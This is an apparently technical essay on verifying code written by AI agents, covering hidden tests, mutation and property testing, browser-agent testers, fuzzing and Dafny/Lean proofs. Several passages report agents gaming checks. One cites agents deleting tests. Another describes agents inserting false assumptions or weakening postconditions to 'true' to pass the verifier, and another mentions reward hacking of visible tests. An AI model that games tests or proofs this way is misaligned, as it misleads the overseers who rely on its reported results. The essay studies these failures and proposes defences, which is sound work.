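Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which suggests more intent than most of these failures show. Even if the agent had ignored the tests, there would be some gap, and the visible score would still overstate how well the program works. For example, if each of three features works in 90% of situations, and their faults are independent, a query that needs all three succeeds only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

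Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

Human supervision didn't remove the gap between visible and held-out results either. The researchers also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under supervision with the help of a large public test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the extra failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, because the public suite contains only valid ones. A password reset could have the same weakness if its tests only used valid links.

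The reset is much smaller than a compiler, though. Every program passed both the visible and hidden tests on Sion and April's small services. Hidden tests are likely to matter more when more features can interact.

### Solved issues that were not solved

Weak tests also accept wrong changes to existing software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches (proposed code changes) that three tools had produced and SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran the rest of each project's tests too, 7.8% of the patches failed.

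The researchers then gave a language model each patch along with the developers' own fix, and asked for tests that one would pass and the other would fail. They found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Impossible to tell | 51 | 66.2% |

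One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that sometimes rejected ordinary points with an error that their coordinates were imaginary. The patch switched off the check in the mode where the error occurred, so the library then accepted ordinary points but also points with imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of the patches counted as correct were wrong, which would have inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The true figure could be much higher, because in most of the inspected cases the issue didn't specify the behavior that differed.

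In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. They had a model add tests for code that a fix affects but no test executes, then write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to reject those patches. The tests based on wrong patches were much more useful than the tests for unexecuted code. The model's initial tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 problems, the tests for unexecuted code raised this to 198, and the tests based on wrong patches raised it to 251.

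The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

These numbers depend on some judgment about what each issue required. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 problems were too closely tied to the developers' fix, and repaired those tests by hand. Without those problems, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or about 15%. In one of the paper's main examples, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before using it. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so people could disagree about whether those patches were wrong.

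Some tests clearly omit part of the required change. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django issue for which the developers' test checked only the function `escape()`. A patch could pass that test without making the necessary change to `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on each copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and a test catches or "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them, and they don't count:

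mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

Here is how the two tests of C5 would do on six mutants:

| Change to the code | Expiry-field test | Clock test |
|---|---|---|
| Never set an expiry time | Caught | Caught |
| Set it to 30 seconds | Missed | Caught |
| Set it to 60 minutes | Missed | Caught |
| Never compare it with the clock | Missed | Caught |
| Refuse the link at exactly 30 minutes, not just after | Missed | Missed |
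| Check expiry before checking for earlier use | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The last mutant refuses the same links with the same message as the original code, so only the other five count toward the score. The expiry-field test catches one of the five, or 20%, and the clock test catches four, or 80%. The developer can catch the mutant that the clock test misses by adding a test at exactly 30 minutes.

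A perfect mutation score doesn't mean the tests match the specification. If the code and tests both wrongly start the 30 minutes at delivery, the tests can still catch every mutant. And if nobody built C6, there is no C6 code to mutate.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) used mutants to measure how well agents write tests from a specification alone. Agents received detailed specifications for 165 command-line programs and wrote a full set of tests for each. The researchers ran the tests on the real program, discarded any that the program failed, and ran the rest on an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement. Separately, the same models wrote programs from the same specifications.

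| Model | Tests that the real program passed | Mutants caught | Reference tests that the model's own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build mostly correct programs, but their tests missed many faults. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the real program to experiment with raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications probably didn't cause the tests to miss those faults.

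Many tests didn't try enough combinations of inputs. One program had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored all but the first. Claude Opus 5 tested it with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed it. Other tests checked too little of the output. When a program had to write a script for a command shell called Elvish, Opus checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so a mutant that wrote a script for a different shell passed.

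Egashira and colleagues deliberately made their mutants hard to catch, and 73% of them fail only one of the hundreds of reference tests, so these scores don't mean that agents' tests miss half of all real faults. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests caught 85% of a different set of faults in much smaller programs.

### Tests that reject correct code

A mutation score measures how well tests detect faults, but not how many correct programs the tests reject. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both, using 619 issues from real projects and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for those issues.

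GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the best result among the 12 agents, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests were fully successful on only 9.2% of the issues, meaning that they detected the original bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. No agent did better on this measure, but the researchers had removed the easiest issues beforehand.

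In one case, a web server failed to start if its settings listed more than one default address. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, but the agent's test ignored it. The agent's test also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests did not require. The issue didn't mention the order or empty lists, and the agent's test rejected about half of the correct patches.

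By Bayes' rule, if half of an agent's patches are correct and every test run gives a verdict, a patch that passes these tests has about an 82% chance of being correct. A patch that fails still has a 36% chance of being correct, so an agent that trusts the failure may spend time changing code that already works.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary test tries a few examples that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For C4, which requires a link to fail on second use, the rule is:

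For every link L and every sequence of actions S,
the number of times L sets a password during S ≤ 1

The tool needs a list of possible actions, such as requesting a link, waiting a few minutes, using a link and restarting the server. It strings these together at random and counts how often each link sets a password. If the server forgets used links when it restarts, the tool might eventually find a failing sequence of 40 actions. Many tools then remove actions one by one until they reach the shortest sequence that still fails:

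> Request a link. Use it. Restart the server. Use it again.

The tool would miss this fault if "restart the server" weren't on its list, and it can't try every sequence, so software that passes may still violate the specification.

A site whose links never work also satisfies the rule, so a better version covers successes as well:

A link sets a password if and only if the user requested it no more than 30 minutes ago, has not requested another since, and has not already set a password with it.

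This one sentence tests C4, C5 and the rule about newer links together, including combinations that nobody listed. It assumes that the new password is acceptable and that the site is running.

There is less evidence on how well language models write such rules than on mutants. In their framework, Sion and April ask the separate test writer for general rules as well as examples, but their results don't show how many faults each kind caught.

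### Who writes, hides and edits the tests

The best test writer is a person, or a model in a fresh context, who has the specification and the names of the operations but not the code. In Sion and April's study, tests written this way caught most of the faults found, and tests written after reading the code caught a smaller number of additional faults.

The agent should see some tests, because it can use them to find its own mistakes. Following the division SpecBench suggests, the agent could see one or two tests for each condition of the password reset, while the hidden tests combine conditions and use different values. One hidden test might request two links, use the newer one and then try the older one. Another might use a link when it is 29 minutes old and try it again at 31 minutes.

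The agent shouldn't be able to edit the hidden tests or the visible ones. Sion and April cite *ImpossibleBench*, which gives agents tests that contradict their specifications and has recorded agents deleting tests. The harness should therefore keep the hidden tests where the agent can't read them, and restore the visible tests from a clean copy before the final run. If the agent thinks a test is wrong, it can explain why in its completion report.

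When a hidden test fails, the agent needs enough information to fix the fault but not enough to fix only the test. Sion and April give it the broken requirement, the input and the result, but not the test's code or a suggested repair:

> C4 failed. A link set a password at 9:05 and another at 9:06. It should have worked only once.

Once a hidden case becomes visible, an agent could write code that handles only that case, so the harness can change the times and accounts before running the test again. It also helps to keep a few tests for a single run at the end, because repeated attempts give a broken build more chances to pass.

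### Hidden tests that go beyond the specification

An agent can't meet a requirement that appears only in a hidden test. In a small pilot by Sion and April, one of 20 programs failed its hidden tests, and only because the tests required a particular result for negative numbers that the task description didn't cover. The 51 undecidable patches in Wang and colleagues' sample raise the same problem.

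A few wrong tests can do a lot of damage if one failure is enough to reject a build. In Sion and April's main study, as few as 0.7% of the separate tests were wrong. But if each test in a set of 100 has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the set has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

The solution is to hide the cases but not the requirements. Each hidden test should name the condition it checks, and someone other than its author should confirm that the specification determines the expected result:

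| Hidden test | Does the specification settle it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An older link fails after a newer request | Yes, in the rule for links | Keep it |
| An expired link shows the words "This link has expired" | No, other wording would do | Check only that the site refuses the link |
| "ANA@example.com" gets a link for the account "ana@example.com" | No, but users would notice | Ask a person, then add the answer to the specification |

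Running the tests on two correct programs with different designs is also useful, because a test that only one of them passes probably depends on the design. The single reference solution in SpecBench shows that a program can pass all of SpecBench's tests, but not that every correct program would.

Some bad tests will still get through, so the agent needs a way to dispute a failure. Sion and April learned this when their own harness ran some tests without their required inputs. Those tests failed on every program, including the reference solution, and at first they helped to block correct programs in most of the runs. In one run, the agent correctly pointed out that the errors came from the tests and left its code unchanged.

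## Using the running product as its users will

A user of the password reset clicks a button, waits for an email and tries to log in. They never call `markLinkUsed` or read a test result. Checking a product as its users do can expose faults that a large set of tests misses. Three researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found this when they used coding agents to rebuild standard Linux programs.

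In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code, using the model Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten command-line utilities in C. These included `grep`, which searches text, `less`, which shows a long file one screen at a time, and `make`, which builds software by following instructions in a makefile. The agents worked from the published manuals and could not read or run the originals. They may have seen the original code in training, but the researchers noticed no similarity between the old and new versions.

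The work went through five stages:

1. The agents turned the manual into a checklist of features and wrote tests for each one. They added publicly available tests where these existed.
2. They designed the program and listed the gaps in the manual, which a person settled.
3. They wrote the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and repairing failures as they went.
4. An agent in a fresh context audited the program against the manual, the checklist and the design, and sent back anything missing or wrong.
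5. Another fresh agent looked for security faults. After each repair, the program went through stage 4 again.

Few teams are this careful. The workflow had a written specification, a list of requirements, tests that came before the code, and separate reviewers.

### Eleven options that did nothing

The new `less` accepted eleven options that had no effect. An option is a letter or word that a user adds to a command to change what it does. The program recognized and stored each of the eleven, but no other code used the stored values. Four audits did not find the problem, nor did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

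Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option changed the output. The test of C5 that checked only whether a link had an expiry time has the same weakness. Better planning wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the design for `less` included a correct note that several options needed incremental scrolling, but the agents never built it.

The rebuilt `make` had bigger problems. It passed all the tests the agents had written and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel in three configurations, from tiny to full, and 17 other packages, including the PostgreSQL database and the video tool FFmpeg. The builds exposed missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

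Building the kernel was a better test than the agents' own tests because its makefiles came from people who had never seen the agents' checklist. If the agents overlooked a feature in the manual, they probably left it out of both the program and the tests. The kernel's developers had used whatever features they needed, often several at once. A failed build is also easy to notice.

A build checks only the features that its makefiles use, so a feature described in the manual could still be missing if none of the 18 projects needed it.

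A password reset has no ready-made equivalent of the Linux kernel. But a company replacing an older reset could replay a month of real requests on the new one, with the emails redirected to test mailboxes. The requests would include addresses typed in capitals, people who clicked the button five times, and accounts from a system the company retired years ago. A company with a new product has no such records, so it would have to ask real users to try the reset.

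### Fuzz testing the finished programs

The finished utilities were quite robust. Shafique and colleagues compared them with the latest human-written versions by fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random input and counts a crash or hang as a failure. They used 4,280 random inputs of up to 100 MB. They also used AFL++, a tool that randomly changes sample inputs and builds on the changes that cause new parts of the program to run. The agents had not been allowed to use fuzz testing during development.

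| Version | Crashes | Hangs | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Agent-written | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The agents' version of each of the ten utilities had no more failures than the human-written version. Both crashes in the agents' code came from older libraries that the human-written versions also use. The agents' code had fewer hangs in total, although the paper's summary describes it as more likely to hang. Hangs made up a larger share of its few failures.

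Some of this advantage came from better design. For example, a makefile can define a macro (a named piece of text) that refers to itself through a function call. The human-written `make` expands such a macro until it runs out of memory for nested calls and crashes, while the agents' version stops at a fixed depth and reports an error.

In other cases, the agents' program avoided a crash by doing less. The human-written `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, can crash when a library mishandles certain characters. The agents' version never runs the faulty code because it handles only basic English characters and silently discards any others typed at its prompt. This counts as a success in fuzz testing, but a user can't fetch a file called `résumé.txt` by typing its name. The human-written `dash`, a program that runs typed commands, can crash on a strange nested construction, which the agents' version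 rejects as a syntax error.

So a good fuzz result shows that a program rarely crashes or hangs, but not that it does what its manual describes. The eleven useless options in `less` would probably have passed, since code that ignores an option is unlikely to crash because of it.

### A browser agent tries the password reset

For a website, the closest thing to building the kernel is an end-to-end test in a browser. A person could test the reset by hand in a few minutes, but would have to repeat the test after every change. A developer could write a script to run it, but the script has to identify each button and field, and a coding agent may arrange them differently each time it builds the page.

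A browser agent avoids this problem. It is a language model that operates a browser and decides what to click by looking at the current page. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works as a tester. It receives a list of steps and an expected result. It reads a structured description of the page's text, buttons and fields, then writes a command such as a click. The program around it runs the command, records what happened and gives the model the new page. This repeats until the model returns a verdict of pass, fail or partial. If the verdict isn't a pass, the coding agent gets a report of the steps taken, where the test failed and what the page showed.

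To test C1 to C4, the tester needs a running copy of the site, a mailbox it can open, and an account. Suppose the account belongs to ana@example.com and its password is "orchard-31".

1. For C1, the tester opens the login page, clicks "Forgot your password?", enters Ana's address and submits the form. It then opens her mailbox and waits for an email with a link. It ignores the message "Check your email" on the site, because a stub could show the same message.
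2. For C2, it opens the link from the email, enters "lantern-58" as the new password and submits the form.
3. For C3, it starts a new browser session, in case the site logged Ana in after the reset. It logs in with "lantern-58", logs out and tries "orchard-31", which should fail.
4. For C4, it opens the link again and tries to set the password "willow-73". The site should refuse. The tester then checks that "willow-73" doesn't log in and that "lantern-58" still does.

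The last step would catch the version of `markLinkUsed` that never saves its change to the database. If the tester also waited ten minutes before opening the email, as a busy user might, the same run would catch links that expire after 30 seconds and the old cleanup job that deletes links every five minutes.

If the email never arrives, the tester can't check C2 to C4 and should report them as "could not run", so that nobody mistakes one fault for four.

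### Vibe Code Bench: complete apps, tested in a browser

Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) used a browser agent to measure how often models can build a complete web application in *Vibe Code Bench*. They wrote 100 specifications in a nontechnical customer's language, for products such as a habit tracker, a parking reservation service and a tool for approving purchases. The coding agent had up to five hours for each application, with a terminal, a browser and a set of standard services.

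A browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then carried out a fixed list of workflows on each finished application. One workflow for a social network was to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. The benchmark has 964 workflows, which average about ten substeps each. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed, and an application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

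The researchers tested 16 models on 50 of the specifications. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest average score, at 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6%. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning scored 1.2%. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better.

Scores on bug-fixing benchmarks predicted these results poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 are 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, which is graded by hidden unit tests, but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench.

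Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows in applications that started successfully. Of these workflows, 46.7% failed because the application lacked a feature that the specification required, and 20.4% failed because of problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right permissions. Wrong data or faulty server logic caused only 1.9% of the failures. Most of these failures would be obvious to anyone who tried the workflow.

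Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 made an average of 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. Stronger models may do more of everything that helps, so the correlation doesn't prove that trying the product improves it.

The 90% rule makes the scores somewhat generous. A workflow with ten substeps can pass with one failure, and in a password reset that failure could be that the link works a second time. A team that uses this method to decide whether to accept a feature should require a pass on every substep that checks a condition.

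### Buttons that do nothing

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests individual controls instead of whole workflows. Its benchmark contains designs for ten web and eight Android applications. People marked 8,487 buttons, fields, links and other controls on the designs and recorded what each one should do. After an agent builds an application, a program looks for each control and tries it, such as by clicking a button or typing in a field. The control gets one score from 0 to 1 for being in the right place and another for behaving as it should.

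The researchers tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness. On the web applications, 13 of the 14 scored lower for behavior (average 0.543) than for placement (average 0.642). GPT-6 Astra had the best placement score, 0.756, but came tenth for behavior, with 0.505, so a screenshot would make its work look better than it was.

In an audit of 12 of these systems, 90.1% of the scored web applications had at least one control that didn't respond when the program tried it. This percentage could be high even if few controls failed, because the web designs have an average of about 325 marked controls each. If an application had 200 controls to check, and each had an independent 1% chance of not responding, the chance of at least one failure would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The average behavior score of 0.543 is better evidence that the problem is widespread.

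Some of the controls reported as unresponsive may also have worked. Guo and colleagues had people examine screenshots from before and after 24 of the checks, and the program's results matched theirs in 88% of cases. An earlier version counted a link as working only if the web address changed, and its results matched people's only half the time. That test misses working links on the many modern sites that change what's on the page without changing the address.

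A control can respond without doing its job, as when the page changes to "Check your email" but the site sends nothing.

A single broken control can also make an otherwise working system unusable. One task in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build a chat service like Slack that runs on three servers. One agent's solution passed the scripted checks of the server and its communication protocols, but a browser agent trying to use the service couldn't get past the registration window, so no user could have reached the chat. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't report how often such failures occurred.

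On tasks like this, Desai and colleagues use the lower of the scripted score and the browser score as the final result. A service that nobody can enter therefore fails, no matter how well its servers work. Averaging the scores could have hidden the problem.

### How often the tester is wrong

A browser agent can misread a page or click the wrong thing, so its verdicts need checking too. Liang and colleagues tested theirs on ten small applications, each in a correct version and a version with one fault. In the faulty calculator, for example, addition performed subtraction. The tester ran two tests on every version:

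| Application | Evaluations | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct version | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Faulty version | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The researchers emphasize that the tester never passed a faulty application, but 20 evaluations can't establish a very low miss rate. Suppose the tester has a probability m of passing a broken case. If the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. The upper limit of the 95% confidence range is the value of m for which this probability is 5%:

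(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05
m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be almost 14%. Bringing that upper limit below 1% would take 299 independent trials without a miss.

The 20 trials also weren't independent, because they came from only ten faulty applications. If the tester always gets both tests of an application right or both wrong, there are effectively ten trials, and the limit rises to about 26%. The faults were also fairly obvious, such as a missing "Add" button and a login button that did nothing. These results are little evidence of how well the tester would catch subtler faults, such as a link that still works after the user has requested another.

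The five failures that the tester reported wrongly are a more immediate problem. In three of them, the tester looked for a control in the wrong way. For example, it searched the calculator for a button labeled "Add" when the button was labeled "+". In the other two, it was too strict about small differences, such as the wording of a confirmation message.

If a tester wrongly fails a quarter of working cases, and its errors are independent, a correct password reset has about a 32% chance of passing all of C1 to C4 (0.75⁴). Rerunning a failed test helps if the error was random, but not if the tester looks for "Add" every time.

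Liang and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt their claim that wrongly failing working code is "conservative but safe" because it only causes an unnecessary repair. When Qwen3.5 both wrote the applications and tested them, 56.2% of its tests ended in failure, many because it made mistakes in using the browser. It used its limited repair attempts on code that worked, and the process dropped 48.8% of the features. With Claude Sonnet as the tester, the failure rate fell to 21.3% and the share of dropped features fell to 12.1%.

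A better tester seemed to help. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 built 20 applications without browser tests, they scored an average of 67.8%, compared with 91.5% when it could deploy and test them as it worked. But the agents had received the final tests at the start, in a different format, so the improvement might be smaller on new tests. Sonnet 4.6 also judged the final results, so it may have repeated the mistakes it made as a tester.

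The choice of model matters a great deal when a browser agent is the judge. Tran and colleagues had people carry out 1,401 substeps on 18 applications and compared their verdicts with those of four models:

| Judge | Average agreement with the human reviewers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |

The reviewers agreed with each other on 89% to 94% of substeps, so the first three models came fairly close to human performance. GPT-5.2 agreed with people less than half the time, even though it was one of the better models at building the applications, so a team can't assume that a good coding model is a good tester. The agreement rate also counts false passes and false failures together, so even at 86% agreement, a team can't tell how many broken features the judge would accept.

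### Giving the model less to judge

A model's judgment can be inconsistent. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether a shopping cart contained only one item. The models gave seven different answers. Such errors accumulate in a test with many steps.

Their tool, WebTestPilot, leaves less to the model's judgment. The model still has to find the relevant information on the page, but it puts this information into named fields and writes exact rules for comparing them. Suppose a test adds a camera to a shopping cart. WebTestPilot records the cart before the click, the camera's price, and the cart afterward. Ordinary code then checks that the earlier items are still there, that the camera has been added, and that

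new subtotal = old subtotal + price of the camera

This can catch a cart that shows the camera but charges for it twice. A tester that only checked that the camera was in the cart would miss the error.

Teoh and colleagues tested their tool, WebTestPilot, on 100 bugs planted in four open-source web applications. Its recall and precision were both 96%. The best of three earlier tools scored 27 points lower on recall and 70 lower on precision. WebTestPilot also found eight bugs in a commercial product during development. These results are much better than a 25% rate of false failures, but the same researchers built the tool and planted the bugs, so an independent test would be useful.

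The same approach works for the password reset. The harness can try to log in with "willow-73" and record whether it gets in, instead of asking a model whether the site "handled the second use correctly". The browser agent can still navigate the page, but it no longer has to decide whether C4 holds.

### Load, rare states and outside services

Even a perfect browser agent usually acts like one patient user under light load, so it can miss faults that appear only when the product has a lot of data or many users. The agents' version of `ptx`, a utility that lists every word in a text with its context, has this kind of fault. When a file has no line breaks, the work for each word grows with the size of the file, so a file ten times as long takes roughly a hundred times as much work. Shafique and colleagues found that a 2.6 MB file took more than ten minutes. The agents wrote it this way even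 though they had been explicitly told to avoid inefficient methods.

A password reset could have a similar fault if it searched through every link the site had ever created. Nobody would notice the delay with the ten links in a test database, but the page might time out with 50 million. A load test should therefore use a database of realistic size and send many requests at once.

Rare situations, such as a server restart between two uses of a link, are hard to reach by clicking through a page. A browser agent is too slow to submit the same link twice within a few milliseconds, but a script can send both requests together. For the chat service in SWE-Marathon, scripted tests shut down one of the three servers and check that the other two keep working. The benchmark uses browser agents to check layout and ease of use, and conventional tests to check data integrity and security.

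Outside services cause trouble both for the agents that build software and for the people who test it. Tran and colleagues included applications that had to send email or take payments through Stripe:

| Model | Neither service (37 apps) | Email only (4) | Stripe only (2) | Both (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 71.3% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.6% | 46.3% | 25.0% | 41.6% |
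| Average of all 16 models | 34.2% | 23.2% | 10.6% | 13.5% |

The last three groups are small, and their applications may be harder in other ways too. Even the successful applications used only test versions of these services. Their emails went to MailHog, which catches messages so that developers can inspect them. A password reset that passed such a test could still fail in use if a real mail provider treated its messages as spam. VISTA leaves out external services, login and permissions, so it covers very little of what a password reset does.

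To check C1 properly, a developer has to send real messages to mailboxes at several providers, including a corporate mailbox that scans links for malware. This test is worth repeating regularly after launch, because a provider can change its spam filter at any time, and no test of the company's own code would detect the change.

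## Proving code correct against a formal specification

In a machine-checked proof, the developer writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it, without running the code. The proof covers every input that the specification allows, so it can rule out faults that a test could miss. For example, a browser test of C5, the condition that a link fails after 30 minutes, might try one link at 29 minutes and another at 31. That test couldn't rule out a fault that appears only at 45 minutes, or only when the clocks change.

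### Proving a small function

In the password reset, a new request cancels earlier links, so the site has to find the time of a user's latest request. Here is a function for this in the style of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Latest(times: seq<int>) returns (latest: int)
  requires |times| > 0
  ensures latest in times
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |times| ==> times[k] <= latest
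{
  latest := times[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |times|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |times|
    invariant latest in times
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> times[k] <= latest
  {
    if times[i] > latest { latest := times[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The function goes through a list of times and stores the latest one so far. `|times|` is the length of the list, and `times[0]` is its first entry.

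The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true when the function starts. Here the list can't be empty. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the function guarantees when it finishes. The result must be one of the times in the list, and no time in the list can be later.

A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the loop starts and after every pass through it. The last invariant here is that none of the first `i` times is later than `latest`. Dafny can't try every possible length of list, so it uses the invariants to reason about any number of passes. It has to establish five things:

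1. The invariants hold at the start. The function has looked at one time, and `latest` is equal to it.
2. Each pass preserves them. If the next time is later than `latest`, it replaces `latest`, and it must also be later than all the times before it. Otherwise `latest` stays the same and is still late enough.
3. The invariants imply the postconditions when the loop ends. At that point `i` equals the length of the list, so "the first `i` times" means all of them.
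4. The loop ends. The number of times left to examine falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.
5. The function never looks for an entry that doesn't exist. The precondition guarantees that `times[0]` exists.

Dafny derives these obligations by a calculation like Dijkstra's weakest preconditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver can't prove one of them, Dafny rejects the function. The code may be wrong, or it may be correct but need another invariant.

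An agent might replace the loop with a line that returns the last entry in the list. This would pass every test that lists the requests in order. Dafny would reject it because the specification doesn't guarantee any order. Two servers with slightly different clocks, for example, could record requests out of order. The agent could add a precondition that the list is in order, but then any verified code that calls the function would have to prove that the list it passes is in order.

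### How well models write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust code, and asked for code with a proof that it met them. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. The tasks differed somewhat between languages, which makes the scores hard to compare. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, avoided this problem by specifying the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

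| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, best single model (September 2025) | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Mixed tasks, solved by at least one of nine models (September 2025) | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| 77 classical algorithms (February 2026) | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The mixed tasks included problems from *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark that covers specifications, code and proofs. At least one model solved 25.4% of these problems in Lean and 87.3% of their Dafny versions.

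*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus could supply the missing proof annotations for 68% of DafnyBench's 782 programs when the benchmark came out in 2024. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for an agent that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the improvement seems to come from letting the model respond to the errors the verifier reports. GPT-5.5 solved 54.6% in a single attempt and 88.9% within the same agent, which could revise its work up to 15 times. But the agent verified only 28.0% of the hardest programming-competition problems.

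Progress in Lean has been even faster, at least on short functions. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set 161 problems. For each one, a model had to write a specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write code and prove the code correct. The best systems originally completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer agents with more time and better tools, and the best completed 59.

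Defects in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team agreed with every finding. On the 78 problems with a sound reference specification and no other defect, GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 72 (92.3%). Claude Opus 4.6 proved code correct against its own specifications on 151 of 157 problems (96.2%), but that figure relies on the agent's judgment that those specifications were valid.

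Larger programs are harder to prove correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 real code repositories to Lean and wrote an average of 63 specifications for each. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, finished 27 of the 43 repositories, and Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but *Vero* counted only complete repositories because an unproved specification may hide a bug. The specifications GPT-5.5 left unproved often depended on the same few invariants, which it never found. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

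Models also do poorly when they have to write the specification for a difficult problem themselves. *VeriContest* (2026) presents 1,006 competition problems in English and requires a specification, Rust code and a proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's problems from the practice site LeetCode.

Agents sometimes try to pass the verifier by cheating. They can add a false assumption, from which the verifier can prove anything, or change a postcondition to `true`. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both tricks. In Vero, for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grader had rejected its proof as cheating. So a harness should keep the specification where the agent can't edit it, and search each proof for such shortcuts.

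### A valid proof of the wrong specification

Suppose a developer specifies a sorting function like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The postcondition requires the output to be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two entries that could be out of order. Dafny would accept the function, and the user would lose all their data. The specification needs a second postcondition:

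```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset records how many times each value appears. If the developer required only that the output contain the same distinct values as the input, the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and still meet the specification.

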